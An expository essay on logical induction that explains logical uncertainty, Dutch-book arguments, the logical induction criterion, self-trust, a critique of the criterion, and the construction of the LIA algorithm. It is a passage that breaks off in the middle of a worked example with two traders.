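# Logical induction and the weaker self-trust it gives a bounded reasoner

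## Uncertainty about logical facts and what a bounded reasoner lacks

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical and logical statements, and improve those probabilities by thinking. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016), and they call any reasoner that meets their standard a logical inductor. Such a reasoner revises its probabilities day after day, and comes to give high probability to many true statements long before anyone has proved them. Some of those statements are about the reasoner's own present and future probabilities. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own reliability. A reasoner able to describe its own future beliefs meets a similar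 obstacle, and cannot defer to those beliefs without exception. A logical inductor still learns to trust its future beliefs in a weaker sense, with a guarantee that uses blurred thresholds rather than sharp ones and holds only in the long run.

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer runs but is unsure of its output. If the input came from a coin toss she did not see, no amount of thinking will settle the question, and she has to look. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the definition of pi, which she knows, already fixes the answer, and she lacks only the time to work it out. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example, call her doubt about the digit logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts and definitions one already has.

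Mathematicians often have this kind of doubt. In a 2014 paper, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Many people presumably became more confident of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie two apart. Probability theory gives no way to work out how much more confident they should have become.

### Why a perfect Bayesian already knows every theorem

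A Bayesian, in the idealised sense, is someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who revises them by Bayes' theorem as observations come in. One of those laws concerns implication. If A implies B, then every possibility in which A holds is also one in which B holds, so the probability of B equals the probability of A plus whatever belongs to the possibilities where B holds without A:

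P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

If A implies B, a perfect Bayesian must give B at least as high a probability as A. This is reasonable when A is "she is in Paris" and B is "she is in France". Now let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it follows from the definitions alone, so any statement implies it, including 1+1=2. The perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of B as she is that 1+1=2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so she must give B probability 0. Most people who had not computed the digit would give B a probability of 10 percent, which the rule forbids in both cases.

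Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the requirement that a reasoner know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, traces this requirement to the ordinary probability axioms, which give every logical truth probability 1 and set the probability that one of several incompatible statements is true equal to the sum of their probabilities. No actual person's beliefs respond to all the logical facts these axioms cover in a language rich enough for science, though the axioms seem harmless when the possibilities are few and easy to survey, as with twenty coin tosses. Bayes' theorem doesn't help either, because it describes how to update on learning something one wasn't already certain of. A perfect Bayesian is certain of every logical truth from the start, so she doesn't change her beliefs when she discovers a proof.

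Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, recognised this problem and proposed a looser form of the laws for limited reasoners. In 1967 Leonard Savage observed that the theory requires a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, took up Savage's problem and looked for a theory that a person of ordinary powers could satisfy.

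A second line of work began with a problem from the history of science. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so by 1915 its probability was already 1, and conditioning on it could not raise the probability of general relativity, yet physicists counted it as strong support. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980. Garber answered in 1983, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, that physicists had learned that the theory implies the anomaly, which only someone who is not logically omniscient could discover. To allow for such learning, he treated each statement of the form "A implies B" as a simple unit with no internal logic, and imposed one main constraint, that whoever is certain of A and of "A implies B" must be certain of B. Eells thought the strategy was sound but its execution inadequate. The constraint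 is weak because, as Garber himself noted, it would also hold if "implies" meant "and". His reasoner also remains omniscient about how sentences combine through "and", "or" and "not".

Other proposals suspend the law about implication until someone has proved that the implication holds. This removes the absurdity about pi but doesn't settle what the probabilities should be in the meantime. For example, a reasoner could give probability 1 both to the claim that a slow program outputs 0 on input 7 and to the claim that it outputs 1 on input 7, then correct herself when the program finishes. She would end up with the right beliefs, but a good reasoner would have taken into account from the beginning that the two claims exclude each other, which takes no computation to see.

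### What a formal theory can settle and what it can describe

Treating such cases exactly requires a definite set of statements and a definite notion of consequence, and a formal theory supplies both. It consists of a language with exact rules of grammar, a set of starting sentences (the axioms), and rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. The most familiar rule derives B from A and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a computer can check it without understanding the subject. A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation, and it is consistent when it never both proves and refutes the same sentence.

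Peano arithmetic is the standard example. Its axioms describe the counting numbers and how successor, addition and multiplication work on them. They also include the principle of induction, by which all numbers have a property if the first number has it and each number that has it is followed by another that does. Most of elementary number theory follows from these axioms. A computer can list the theorems by trying every possible proof in order of length, so every provable sentence eventually appears, as does the negation of every refutable one.

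Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and J. B. Rosser in a sharper form a few years later, that any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic has sentences that it neither proves nor refutes. Logicians call these sentences independent of the theory. The sentence expressing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, for example, is independent of Peano arithmetic. Under standard probability theory, a perfect Bayesian who accepts the axioms may give an independent sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, as long as her probabilities are coherent. Logical omniscience requires her to be certain only about the sentences that the theory proves or refutes, but no general procedure can tell a limited reasoner which sentences those are.

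Sentences about adding and multiplying can describe computer programs because, as Gödel showed, numbers can stand for other things. A number can encode the text of a program, a snapshot of a computer's memory, or an entire run, since a run is just a finite list of snapshots. Whether each snapshot follows from the one before, by the program's instructions, is then a question of arithmetic. "This program outputs 0 on input 7" becomes "there is a number that encodes a run of this program, starting with 7 and ending with 0". Proofs are also finite lists, so numbers can encode them too. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, this gives Peano arithmetic a sentence for "some number encodes a proof of such-and-such", which other proofs within the theory can use.

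If a program that always halts gives output y on input n, Peano arithmetic can also prove that it gives y and no other output. The obvious proof retraces the run, so a long run gives a long proof. But the sentence about the output can still be short, because writing it takes only the text of the program. A bounded reasoner therefore faces any number of questions that are quick to write down but slow to answer. Even when a sum is written out as a long row of ones, most people have to count them before they can say whether the total is odd or even. Garrabrant and colleagues picture their reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, one column of probabilities per day. This separates the beliefs she has reached from those she could reach with more work.

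A program computes those columns, so arithmetic can describe that program too. For example, arithmetic has a sentence that means "on day 100 the reasoner's probability for the twin prime conjecture is below one half". Many logicians who study knowledge and belief add special symbols for "knows" or "believes" to their language. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) do without them in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, since ordinary arithmetic is enough.

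A sentence can even be about its own probability. Let F be the formula "filling the blank in formula number x with the number x gives a sentence whose probability on day 100 is below one half", where x marks the blank. F has its own code number, say k. Filling F's blank with k gives a sentence about the result of filling the blank in formula number k with k. Since formula number k is F, that result is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below one half on day 100.

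No program, however fast, can be logically omniscient. Such a program would give a final answer for each sentence, always 1 for those that Peano arithmetic proves and 0 for those it refutes. But for any program that gives final answers, there is a sentence that is true exactly when the program's answer for it is below one half. If the answer is below one half, Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence by checking the program's run, so the answer should have been 1. If the answer is one half or more, Peano arithmetic can refute the sentence in the same way, so the answer should have been 0. A reasoner who revises her probabilities also faces such sentences, but she can correct her errors. If a sentence is true exactly when her probability for it on day 100 is below one half, that probability will be off by at least one half, but on some later day she can look up what she wrote and revise it.

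### Bets that lose for certain

The laws of probability are hard to satisfy, but one of the main arguments for accepting them is based on betting. In this argument, a person who gives a sentence a probability of 70 percent regards 70 cents as a fair price for a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and she will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by her own prices, that together lose her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book.

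Suppose A implies B, but someone violates the law about implication by pricing A at 70 cents and B at 50. A bookie sells her a share of A and buys a share of B from her, which leaves her 20 cents down. If A is true, then so is B, and she collects a dollar on A but owes a dollar on B. If both are false, neither share pays anything. If B is true and A is false, she owes a further dollar, so she loses at least 20 cents in every case.

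The weak point in de Finetti's argument is the phrase "whatever happens", which covers only logically possible cases. Suppose the person who prices "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents bets with a bookie who has computed the digit. If it is a 7, he buys a share from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. Otherwise, he sells her a worthless share for 10 cents. Either way, her loss is certain in de Finetti's sense, because the digit is the same in every logically possible case, so a single bet makes a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Eells made this objection in 1990. The bookie needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks, so by de Finetti's argument she is irrational merely because she has not yet finished a calculation.

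Hacking proposed counting every case that the person has not yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. Her 10-cent price then passes, because she has not worked out whether the digit is a 7. Taken alone, this test is too lenient, since a person who never stops to reason rules out very little and so can hardly fail. The reasoner who was certain of two incompatible outputs would pass until she noticed the conflict. A better test would penalise her only for missing what is easy to find. Garrabrant and colleagues get one by limiting the bookie as well, allowing only betting strategies that an efficient algorithm could produce.

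### Trusting what one will think later

Someone working on a hard problem usually expects to know more about it tomorrow. She can't predict which way her opinion will move, because if she could, she would have reason to move it now. But she can treat tomorrow's opinion as better informed than today's. Suppose she is checking a long proof, thinks it 60 percent likely to be correct, and learns that after another day of checking she will be 95 percent confident. It would be strange for her to stay at 60, because she now has good reason to think that there are details that will persuade her, even though she doesn't know what they are.

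A reasoner trusts her future beliefs, in this sense, if she would adopt them now on learning what they will be. She need not expect to be certain tomorrow, or to be right. But she must expect to think at least as well then as she does today, so she would not trust them if she expected to be drunk when she did the checking.

A bounded reasoner needs some trust in her future beliefs because she has to decide how far to rely on work she has not done yet. The perfect Bayesian does not need such trust for theorems, since her beliefs about them will be the same tomorrow as today. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the wish for self-trust back to David Hilbert's time, when mathematicians were looking for systems of logic that could establish their own reliability. Gödel, Kleene and Rosser showed that strong versions of this are impossible for formal proof. Human mathematicians still rely on their own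 future reasoning most of the time, and this works fairly well. For a reasoner who assigns probabilities, self-trust is difficult when a sentence's truth depends on the probability she will later give it, as with the sentence built from F.

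## The standard a logical inductor must meet

Garrabrant and colleagues turn the idea of a limited bookie into a definition by treating the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and asking whether anyone with limited computing time could keep making money from them forever. Each of the definition's few parts involves a choice, and the later results about self-trust depend on these choices.

### Prices, proofs and open worlds

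A pricing gives every sentence of the language a price, which must be a fraction between 0 and 1 that a program can compute. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day, which form the columns of the reasoner's spreadsheet. Pₙ(A) is her probability for A on day n, and also the price in dollars at which she must both buy and sell shares of A that day, in any quantity.

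A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, …, each of which includes the one before. Dₙ holds what someone has proved by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can read Dₙ on day n and must give sensible probabilities to sentences that are not in it yet. The definition also allows sentences about things outside mathematics, such as the pixels of a webcam image.

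A world W assigns true or false to every sentence, with W(A) = 1 if A is true in W and W(A) = 0 if A is false. Many worlds are logically impossible, but a limited reasoner can't tell which, so the definition uses a test she can carry out. A world is open on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B both are. Simple equations, and sentences that begin "every number" or "some number", count as units with no internal logic. An open world can therefore make "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false, until Dₙ contains "if every number is even, then 3 is even". As Dₙ grows, fewer worlds stay open. In the standard example, the worlds that stay open for ever are exactly those consistent with Peano arithmetic.

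In logical induction, only the worlds must follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's prices may violate these rules for a while, whereas Garber's reasoner had to follow them in her own beliefs.

### What a trader can do

A trading strategy for day n is an order for shares in which the quantities are formulas rather than fixed numbers. A strategy that trades the sentences A₁ to Aₖ has the form

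T = q₁ · (A₁ − Pₙ(A₁)) + … + qₖ · (Aₖ − Pₙ(Aₖ)).

Each q is a formula for the number of shares, and a negative number means a sale. Each bracket stands for buying one share at the day's price, so the order includes the cost of the shares. The order's value in a world W is the number you get by replacing each sentence with 1 if it is true in W and 0 if it is false.

The formulas can use any prices from day n or earlier. They combine these prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by a quantity that is at least 1. A trader might buy a number of shares equal to the price of A on day 6 minus the price of B on day 7, or 0 if that is negative. If the prices are 50 and 20 cents, the trader buys 0.3 shares. All such formulas are continuous, meaning the quantity never jumps when a price changes slightly.

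Suppose that on some day "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader who knows some arithmetic, and who thinks the market too sure of Goldbach, buys 4 shares of the first sentence and sells 3 of the second and 1 of the third. His net cost is

4 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.98 = 2.47 dollars.

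At the day's prices the order has a net value of zero, because he paid 2.47 dollars for holdings priced at 2.47 dollars. In a world where 1+1 is 2, he collects 4 dollars and owes nothing on the second sentence, so he is ahead by 1.53 dollars if Goldbach's conjecture is false and by 53 cents if it is true. But if nobody has yet proved that 1+1=2, there is also an open world in which his 4 shares are worthless and he owes 4 dollars on the shares he sold, for a total loss of 6.47 dollars. The trade is good only if later proofs rule such worlds out.

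A trader can also profit without knowing anything about the subject. A sentence A and its double negation "not not A" have the same truth value in every open world, so a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading as many shares of each as the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 60, he buys 0.2 shares of A for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not A" for 12. Whatever he later collects on one he owes on the other, so he keeps 4 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues let traders see the current prices so that they can find such inconsistencies.

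A trader is a sequence of trading strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, with one formula for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, which means the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It helps to picture such a trader as a person who thinks for a while each morning, with a little more time each day, and then writes down instructions to be applied to that day's prices.

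### When a trader exploits the market

After n days, the trader's holdings are the sum of his orders so far, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is his net worth if W is the true world. He exploits the market if the set of values

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W open on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In words, there is some sum that he never risks losing more than, judging by the worlds open at the time, while there is no limit to what he might have gained.

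In the simplest case, the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Until someone proves the sentence, there are open worlds in which it is false and the trader has lost everything it spent. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 onwards the sentence is true in every open world, so each share the trader buys adds 50 cents to its worth. It is $500 ahead by day 1,000, and its gains can keep growing without limit. If the proof arrives on day t instead, the trader never risks more than t/2 dollars, so it exploits the market however long the proof takes.

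A trader can profit even from shares that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither proves nor refutes either sentence alone, so the reasoner never has to pay out on a share of either. For example, A could be any independent sentence and B a disguised form of its negation. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents each and 10 shares of B at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. Once "A or B" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two sentences is true in every open world, so his shares are worth at least 10 dollars and he is at least 5 dollars ahead. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices and he keeps buying, he exploits the market. The definition therefore constrains her prices for independent sentences as well as for theorems.

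A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a logical inductor over that process. Levine states the condition as a requirement that no polynomial-time trader make unbounded profit with bounded risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process a program can produce prices that meet the criterion, using a fixed-point argument to find them.

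### Why the trader's losses must have a limit

Without a limit on losses, no market could meet the standard. For any independent sentence A, one trader could buy a share every day while another sells one every day. If the price on some day is p, the buyer gains 1 − p in worlds where A is true, and the seller gains p in worlds where A is false. These gains add up to 1 dollar a day, so at least one of the traders has unlimited gains in some open world, whatever the prices are. Neither has found a mistake, since each could lose just as heavily in other open worlds that no proof will ever rule out. The limit on losses excludes such gambling.

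The size of the limit makes no difference. A trader who might lose 1,000 dollars can divide all his orders by 1,000, and his gains will still grow without bound.

Since only unlimited gains count as exploitation, the reasoner may lose any finite amount while she learns. This makes the criterion possible to meet, but it also means the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that replacing a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with nonsense would still leave a logical inductor.

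### Why trades must vary continuously with the prices

The construction from F showed that a sentence can be true exactly when the reasoner's price for it on a given day is below 50 cents. Call such a liar sentence L, and suppose a trader follows a sharp rule, buying one share of L if its price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise.

At any price below 50 cents, L is true. If the price is 49 cents, he buys a share, collects a dollar and gains 51 cents. At 50 cents or more, L is false, and he gains at least 50 cents by selling a worthless share. So no price is stable, because he can always gain by buying or selling. With a new liar sentence each day, he could keep gaining at least 50 cents a day, whatever the prices.

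This trader has no stable price because he goes from buying one share to selling one without passing through zero. Suppose instead that his order falls steadily from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one share at 51. At 49.9 cents he buys a tenth of a share, and at 50 cents he does nothing. L is false at 50 cents, so he would gain by selling there, but a continuous rule can't sell at 50 cents and also buy at every price just below it. If a continuous rule buys at one price and sells at another, then at some price in between it does neither. He can shrink the 2-cent range over which he switches from buying to selling to a millionth of a cent, but not to zero.

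Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices, because a small enough change in them barely affects his trades. The requirement excludes the trader who would win whatever the prices were, but his profits wouldn't show that the reasoner had made a mistake she could have avoided. Garrabrant and colleagues also argue that a market needs something like continuity to have accurate beliefs about itself.

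Other rules could serve the same purpose. For example, a trader with a cut-off at 50 cents could accept, at exactly that price, any quantity between buying one share and selling one, including no trade. Or the rules could hide the prices and show him only a random verdict of "true" or "false" for each sentence, with probabilities set by the prices.

### Why the trader's time must have a limit

Continuity doesn't stop a trader who has enough time to run the reasoner's program. He can work out in advance what price she will give L, then order one share if it will be below 50 cents or sell one if it won't. His order is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the prices, so it counts as continuous. He gains at least 50 cents each time, and if he waits for a proof to settle each bet before he makes the next, he never has more than 50 cents at risk. So some trader with unlimited time can exploit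 any market that a program produces, at least if the deductive process eventually settles such bets. The same argument shows that a logical inductor's prices must take longer than polynomial time to compute, since otherwise a polynomial-time trader could work them out too.

Some limit is therefore necessary, but it need not be polynomial time. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call this choice "not crucial to the definition". They could have allowed traders only n² steps, which would give a faster but less capable inductor. Polynomial time is convenient partly because a trader can run one polynomial-time procedure inside another and stay within the limit.

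*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a logical inductor for one time limit contains inductors for more generous limits. Suppose we keep only a logical inductor's prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2^n), and do the same with the deductive process. Even traders whose running time grows exponentially with n can't exploit the remaining prices. If one could, an ordinary trader could exploit the original market by copying that trader on the days kept and doing nothing on the others, which is impossible. The ordinary trader has time to do this because the day numbers grow so fast that the copying takes only polynomial time in the day number. The converse doesn't hold, because prices that are good on the days kept might swing wildly in between.

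### How the criterion weakens the Dutch book condition

The person who priced "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents fails de Finetti's condition because of a single bet, but she passes the logical induction criterion. One bet costs her at most 90 cents, and she fails only if a trader with limited time could keep finding such bets forever while his own possible losses stayed bounded. The criterion also differs in that a trader's worth on a given day depends on the worlds not yet ruled out by that day, rather than on the logically possible ones.

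The criterion also covers how beliefs change. Ramsey's argument was about the laws that a person's degrees of belief should satisfy at a single time. Philosophers later applied the same idea to changes in belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Garrabrant and colleagues apply their criterion to a whole sequence of beliefs, so a trader can profit by buying a sentence on one day and selling it on another.

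The new condition is stricter in one respect. A Dutch book must make money in every case, whereas a trader exploits the market if his gains are unlimited in some open worlds and his losses are limited in all of them. A lottery ticket that costs 1 dollar and might pay any amount is not a Dutch book, because it can lose money. But a trader who can keep raising his possible winnings from such tickets, without ever risking more than a fixed sum, exploits the market.

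Garrabrant and colleagues defend the criterion mainly by showing what follows from it. They list seventeen things that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed the criterion to secure only two: that a program can compute the probabilities, and that nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They then derive ten more, including self-trust. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, although several of the ten hold only in the long run.

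### Whether the criterion is too strict

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, uses this stricter part of the definition to show that prices that never change can't satisfy the criterion. The argument uses an endless list of yes-or-no facts about which the deductive process never proves anything. There are 2 possible descriptions of the first fact, 4 of the first two, and 1,024 of the first ten. Exactly one description of each length is true. The prices of the 1,024 descriptions must add up to 1 dollar, or a trader could profit from the difference every day. At least one description therefore costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar.

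A trader can go through all the descriptions in turn. Each day he sells the shares he bought the day before for exactly what he paid, because the prices never change, and spends 1 dollar on the next description. He is never down by more than a dollar. But when he reaches the cheapest description of the first ten facts, he gets at least 1,024 shares, and in an open world where that description is true he is at least 1,023 dollars ahead. With longer descriptions his possible gains grow without limit, so he exploits the market.

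The post constructs such a row from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A reply points out that some of these statements imply others, so not every combination of answers is possible. But it also explains how to replace the statements with self-referential sentences, and the argument still works with that change.

A logical inductor's probabilities settle towards limits, which we might think of as the opinions the inductor would reach with infinite time to think. Oddly, if a market used those limits as its prices from the first day, a trader could exploit it. No program could produce such a market, since its prices would be logically omniscient. Still, Diffractor concludes that the criterion seems too strong, because it constrains how the prices approach their limits as well as what the limits are. Diffractor suggests two ways to weaken it. One is to ignore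 gains that occur only in a set of worlds with total probability zero. The other is to count a trader as exploiting the market only if his worth grows towards infinity in some world. In this example, his worth doesn't, because even in his best world he is usually down a dollar and only occasionally far ahead.

The reply argues that the second change would not be enough. A trader could spend half a dollar on a sentence, a quarter on that sentence combined with a second, an eighth on the combination of three, and so on, choosing the sentences so that a share of each costs no more than he spends on it. He then holds at least one share of each and has spent at most 1 dollar in total. In a world where all the sentences are true, his worth grows without bound. The reply only sketches this argument and does not make the trades continuous, a step that it says should be routine.

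In later online discussion, one critic found the result troubling enough to give up on logical induction, while a defender called it puzzling but far from damning. The defender described an unpublished weaker criterion that does allow constant prices, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the work on the main proof. The defender said this matters less than it seems to if we ask for something that Garrabrant and colleagues' definition leaves out.

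Garrabrant and colleagues define their criterion relative to a single deductive process. Someone who knew in advance what that process would prove could tailor prices to it, and those prices might meet the criterion without any learning from the proofs. The defender therefore thinks that Garrabrant and colleagues should have focused on rules that turn whatever has been proved so far into prices, and required such a rule to meet the criterion for every deductive process. The unpublished result is supposed to show that, under this requirement, exactly the same rules meet the weak and original criteria. But the defender was citing the theorem from memory, allowed that it might need further technical assumptions, and had not written it up when others later asked for it.

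The case for requiring success on every deductive process rests on the difference between learning and foreknowledge, so it doesn't depend on that theorem. The requirement also adds little difficulty for Garrabrant and colleagues, because their algorithm takes any deductive process as input and produces a logical inductor over it.

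## How to compute probabilities that meet the standard

The logical induction criterion looks hard to meet because the reasoner has to withstand infinitely many traders at once, and has to set prices that suit the day's orders when those orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program, LIA, and prove that it meets the criterion. LIA takes any deductive process as input and uses three routines. MarketMaker finds prices at which a given trader gains almost nothing. Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed sum. TradingFirm merges budgeted versions of all the efficient traders into one. Each day, LIA gives the merged trader's order to MarketMaker and uses the resulting prices as the reasoner's probabilities.

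### Prices at which one trader gains almost nothing

Suppose the reasoner has one trader's formulas for the day in front of her. They involve finitely many sentences. For any list V of prices for those sentences, let q(A) be the number of shares of A that he would order at those prices, with a negative number for a sale. MarketMaker is based on a rule for adjusting the prices:

new price of A = max(0, min(1, V(A) + q(A))).

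The rule raises the price of A by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number he would sell, and the maximum and minimum keep the result between 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it odd, but they only need prices that the rule leaves unchanged.

At such prices, he doesn't trade any sentence priced strictly between 0 and 1, since an order would have moved the price. He may still buy a sentence priced at 1 dollar, because the price can't rise further, or sell one priced at 0, because the price can't fall further. Neither trade can make money, since a share never pays more than a dollar and selling one for nothing brings in nothing. His whole order is therefore worth at most zero in every world.

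Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. It states that any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. With one sentence, the graph of the adjustment rule is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must cross the diagonal, where the new price equals the old one. With ten sentences, the possible price lists form a ten-dimensional cube. The adjustment rule is continuous because the traders' formulas are, and Garrabrant and colleagues required traders to be continuous so that they could use this theorem.

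The theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and simply repeating the adjustment may not work. The earlier trader, whose order falls steadily from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one at 51, stops trading at 50 cents, so that is the fixed point. But if the price starts at 49.9 cents, he buys a tenth of a share, and the rule raises the price to 59.9 cents. There he sells a whole share, and the price drops to 0. He then buys a share, which raises the price to 1 dollar, and sells one, which drops it back to 0, and the price keeps alternating between 0 and 1 dollar forever.

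The fixed point may also involve irrational numbers, whereas the reasoner's prices must be fractions. On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any list of fractions at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The trader's gain in each world varies continuously with the prices, so every list close enough to the fixed point passes this test, and some of those lists consist of fractions. Each list can be tested in finitely many steps, because only the truth values of the k sentences in the order matter, and there are 2^k ways to assign them. MarketMaker tests all possible lists of fractions one by one and returns the first that passes, and this search always ends because a suitable list exists.

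If the reasoner sets her prices this way every day, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which never exceeds 1 dollar. He therefore can't exploit the market, whatever his strategy and whatever the deductive process later proves. MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process, since it checks every assignment of truth values, including impossible ones. Any sentence outside the trader's order gets a price of 0.

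### Limiting what a trader can lose

The algorithm handles many traders by combining their orders into one. One trader's losses could cancel out another's gains and spoil the combination. Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader to a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number.

On day n, consider a world W that is still open. If W is the true world, the trader has b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) dollars left from earlier trading, and today's order would lose him −W(Tₙ) dollars. Budgeter multiplies his order by the smallest value, over all the open worlds, of

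1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁))).

Suppose a trader has a budget of 1 dollar, is already down 80 cents in some open world, and places a new order that could lose another 50 cents there. The trader has only 20 cents left to lose in that world, so Budgeter cuts the order to 40 percent of its size, or less if another open world requires a larger cut. An order that fits the budget in every open world goes through unchanged. Once the trader's original orders, before any cuts, would have used up the whole budget in some world open at the time, Budgeter cancels all later orders, even if a later proof rules that world out.

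The scaled order is still a formula of the permitted kind. The earlier prices are fixed, so while the trader is still active, the money he has left in each open world is a fixed positive number, and dividing by it is the same as multiplying by a fraction. The only other division is by the maximum, which is at least 1, so the order still varies continuously with today's prices.

A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough never to affect its trades. The version of the trader with that budget makes the same trades, so it exploits the market too. The algorithm tries every budget, so it doesn't have to identify which one is large enough.

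### One trader that stands in for all the others

TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so TradingFirm can't pick out the efficient programs directly. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard trick of listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trade that day. Every trader in the list is therefore efficient, and the list includes every efficient trader because some polynomial limits the running time of its program.

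The trader in place k joins the firm on day k and works with every budget at once. The firm's order on day n is the sum, over all places k up to n and all budgets b = 1, 2, 3, …, of

2^(−k−b) × (trader k's order, held to budget b).

A program can work out the sum even though it covers infinitely many budgets. The prices in the formulas always lie between 0 and 1, so the program can calculate a limit on what each trader could have lost by day n. Budgets above this limit don't change the trader's order, so the program can add up their weights and attach the total to a single copy of the order.

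The weights limit the firm's total losses to 2 dollars. A version with budget b never loses more than b dollars, so the firm never loses more than the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all places k and budgets b. The factors 2^(−k) add up to 1, and the terms b × 2^(−b) add up to 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2, so the whole sum is 2.

### Why no efficient trader can exploit the result

On day n, TradingFirm takes the earlier prices and the sentences proved so far, and writes out the firm's order. The order is a formula that gives the firm's trades at any possible prices, so TradingFirm can write it before the day's prices exist. MarketMaker then uses the order to find those prices.

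The proof that these prices meet the criterion takes only a few lines. Suppose that some efficient trader exploits them. He appears at some place k in the list, and some budget b is large enough not to affect him. He misses the first k − 1 days, but this changes his worth by at most a fixed amount, so he still exploits the market. Write B for his budgeted orders and F for the firm's. The firm holds 2^(−k−b) of his position, and everyone else together can lose it at most 2 dollars. So on every day n and in every open world W,

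W(F₁ + … + Fₙ) ≥ 2^(−k−b) × W(B₁ + … + Bₙ) − 2.

If an efficient trader exploited the prices, his possible gains would be unlimited, and so would the firm's, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited amount is still unlimited. But MarketMaker keeps the firm from ever getting more than 1 dollar ahead, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

The same inequality limits each trader's winnings. A trader in place k who needs a budget of b can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For a trader in twentieth place with a budget of 1 dollar, that is about 6.3 million dollars. The criterion is met because the limit is finite, but a limit this large does little to guarantee good probabilities early on.

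*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) presents a variant of this construction that sets prices near the equilibrium of a single combined trader. A trader who keeps winning makes up a growing share of the combined order, and one who loses too much goes bankrupt. The argument has the same two steps. If any trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, but setting prices near its equilibrium prevents that.

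### A market with one sentence and two traders

Suppose the firm trades only one sentence, A, and has only two traders. At a price of p dollars, a doubter wants 0.6 − p shares and an optimist wants 0.9 − p. The doubter therefore sells if the price is above 60 cents, and the optimist buys if it is below 90. If they come first and second in the list and no budget affects them, their weights add up to 1/2 and 1/4 over all the budgets. These weights are only illustrative, since the order of the list is arbitrary. The firm's order is

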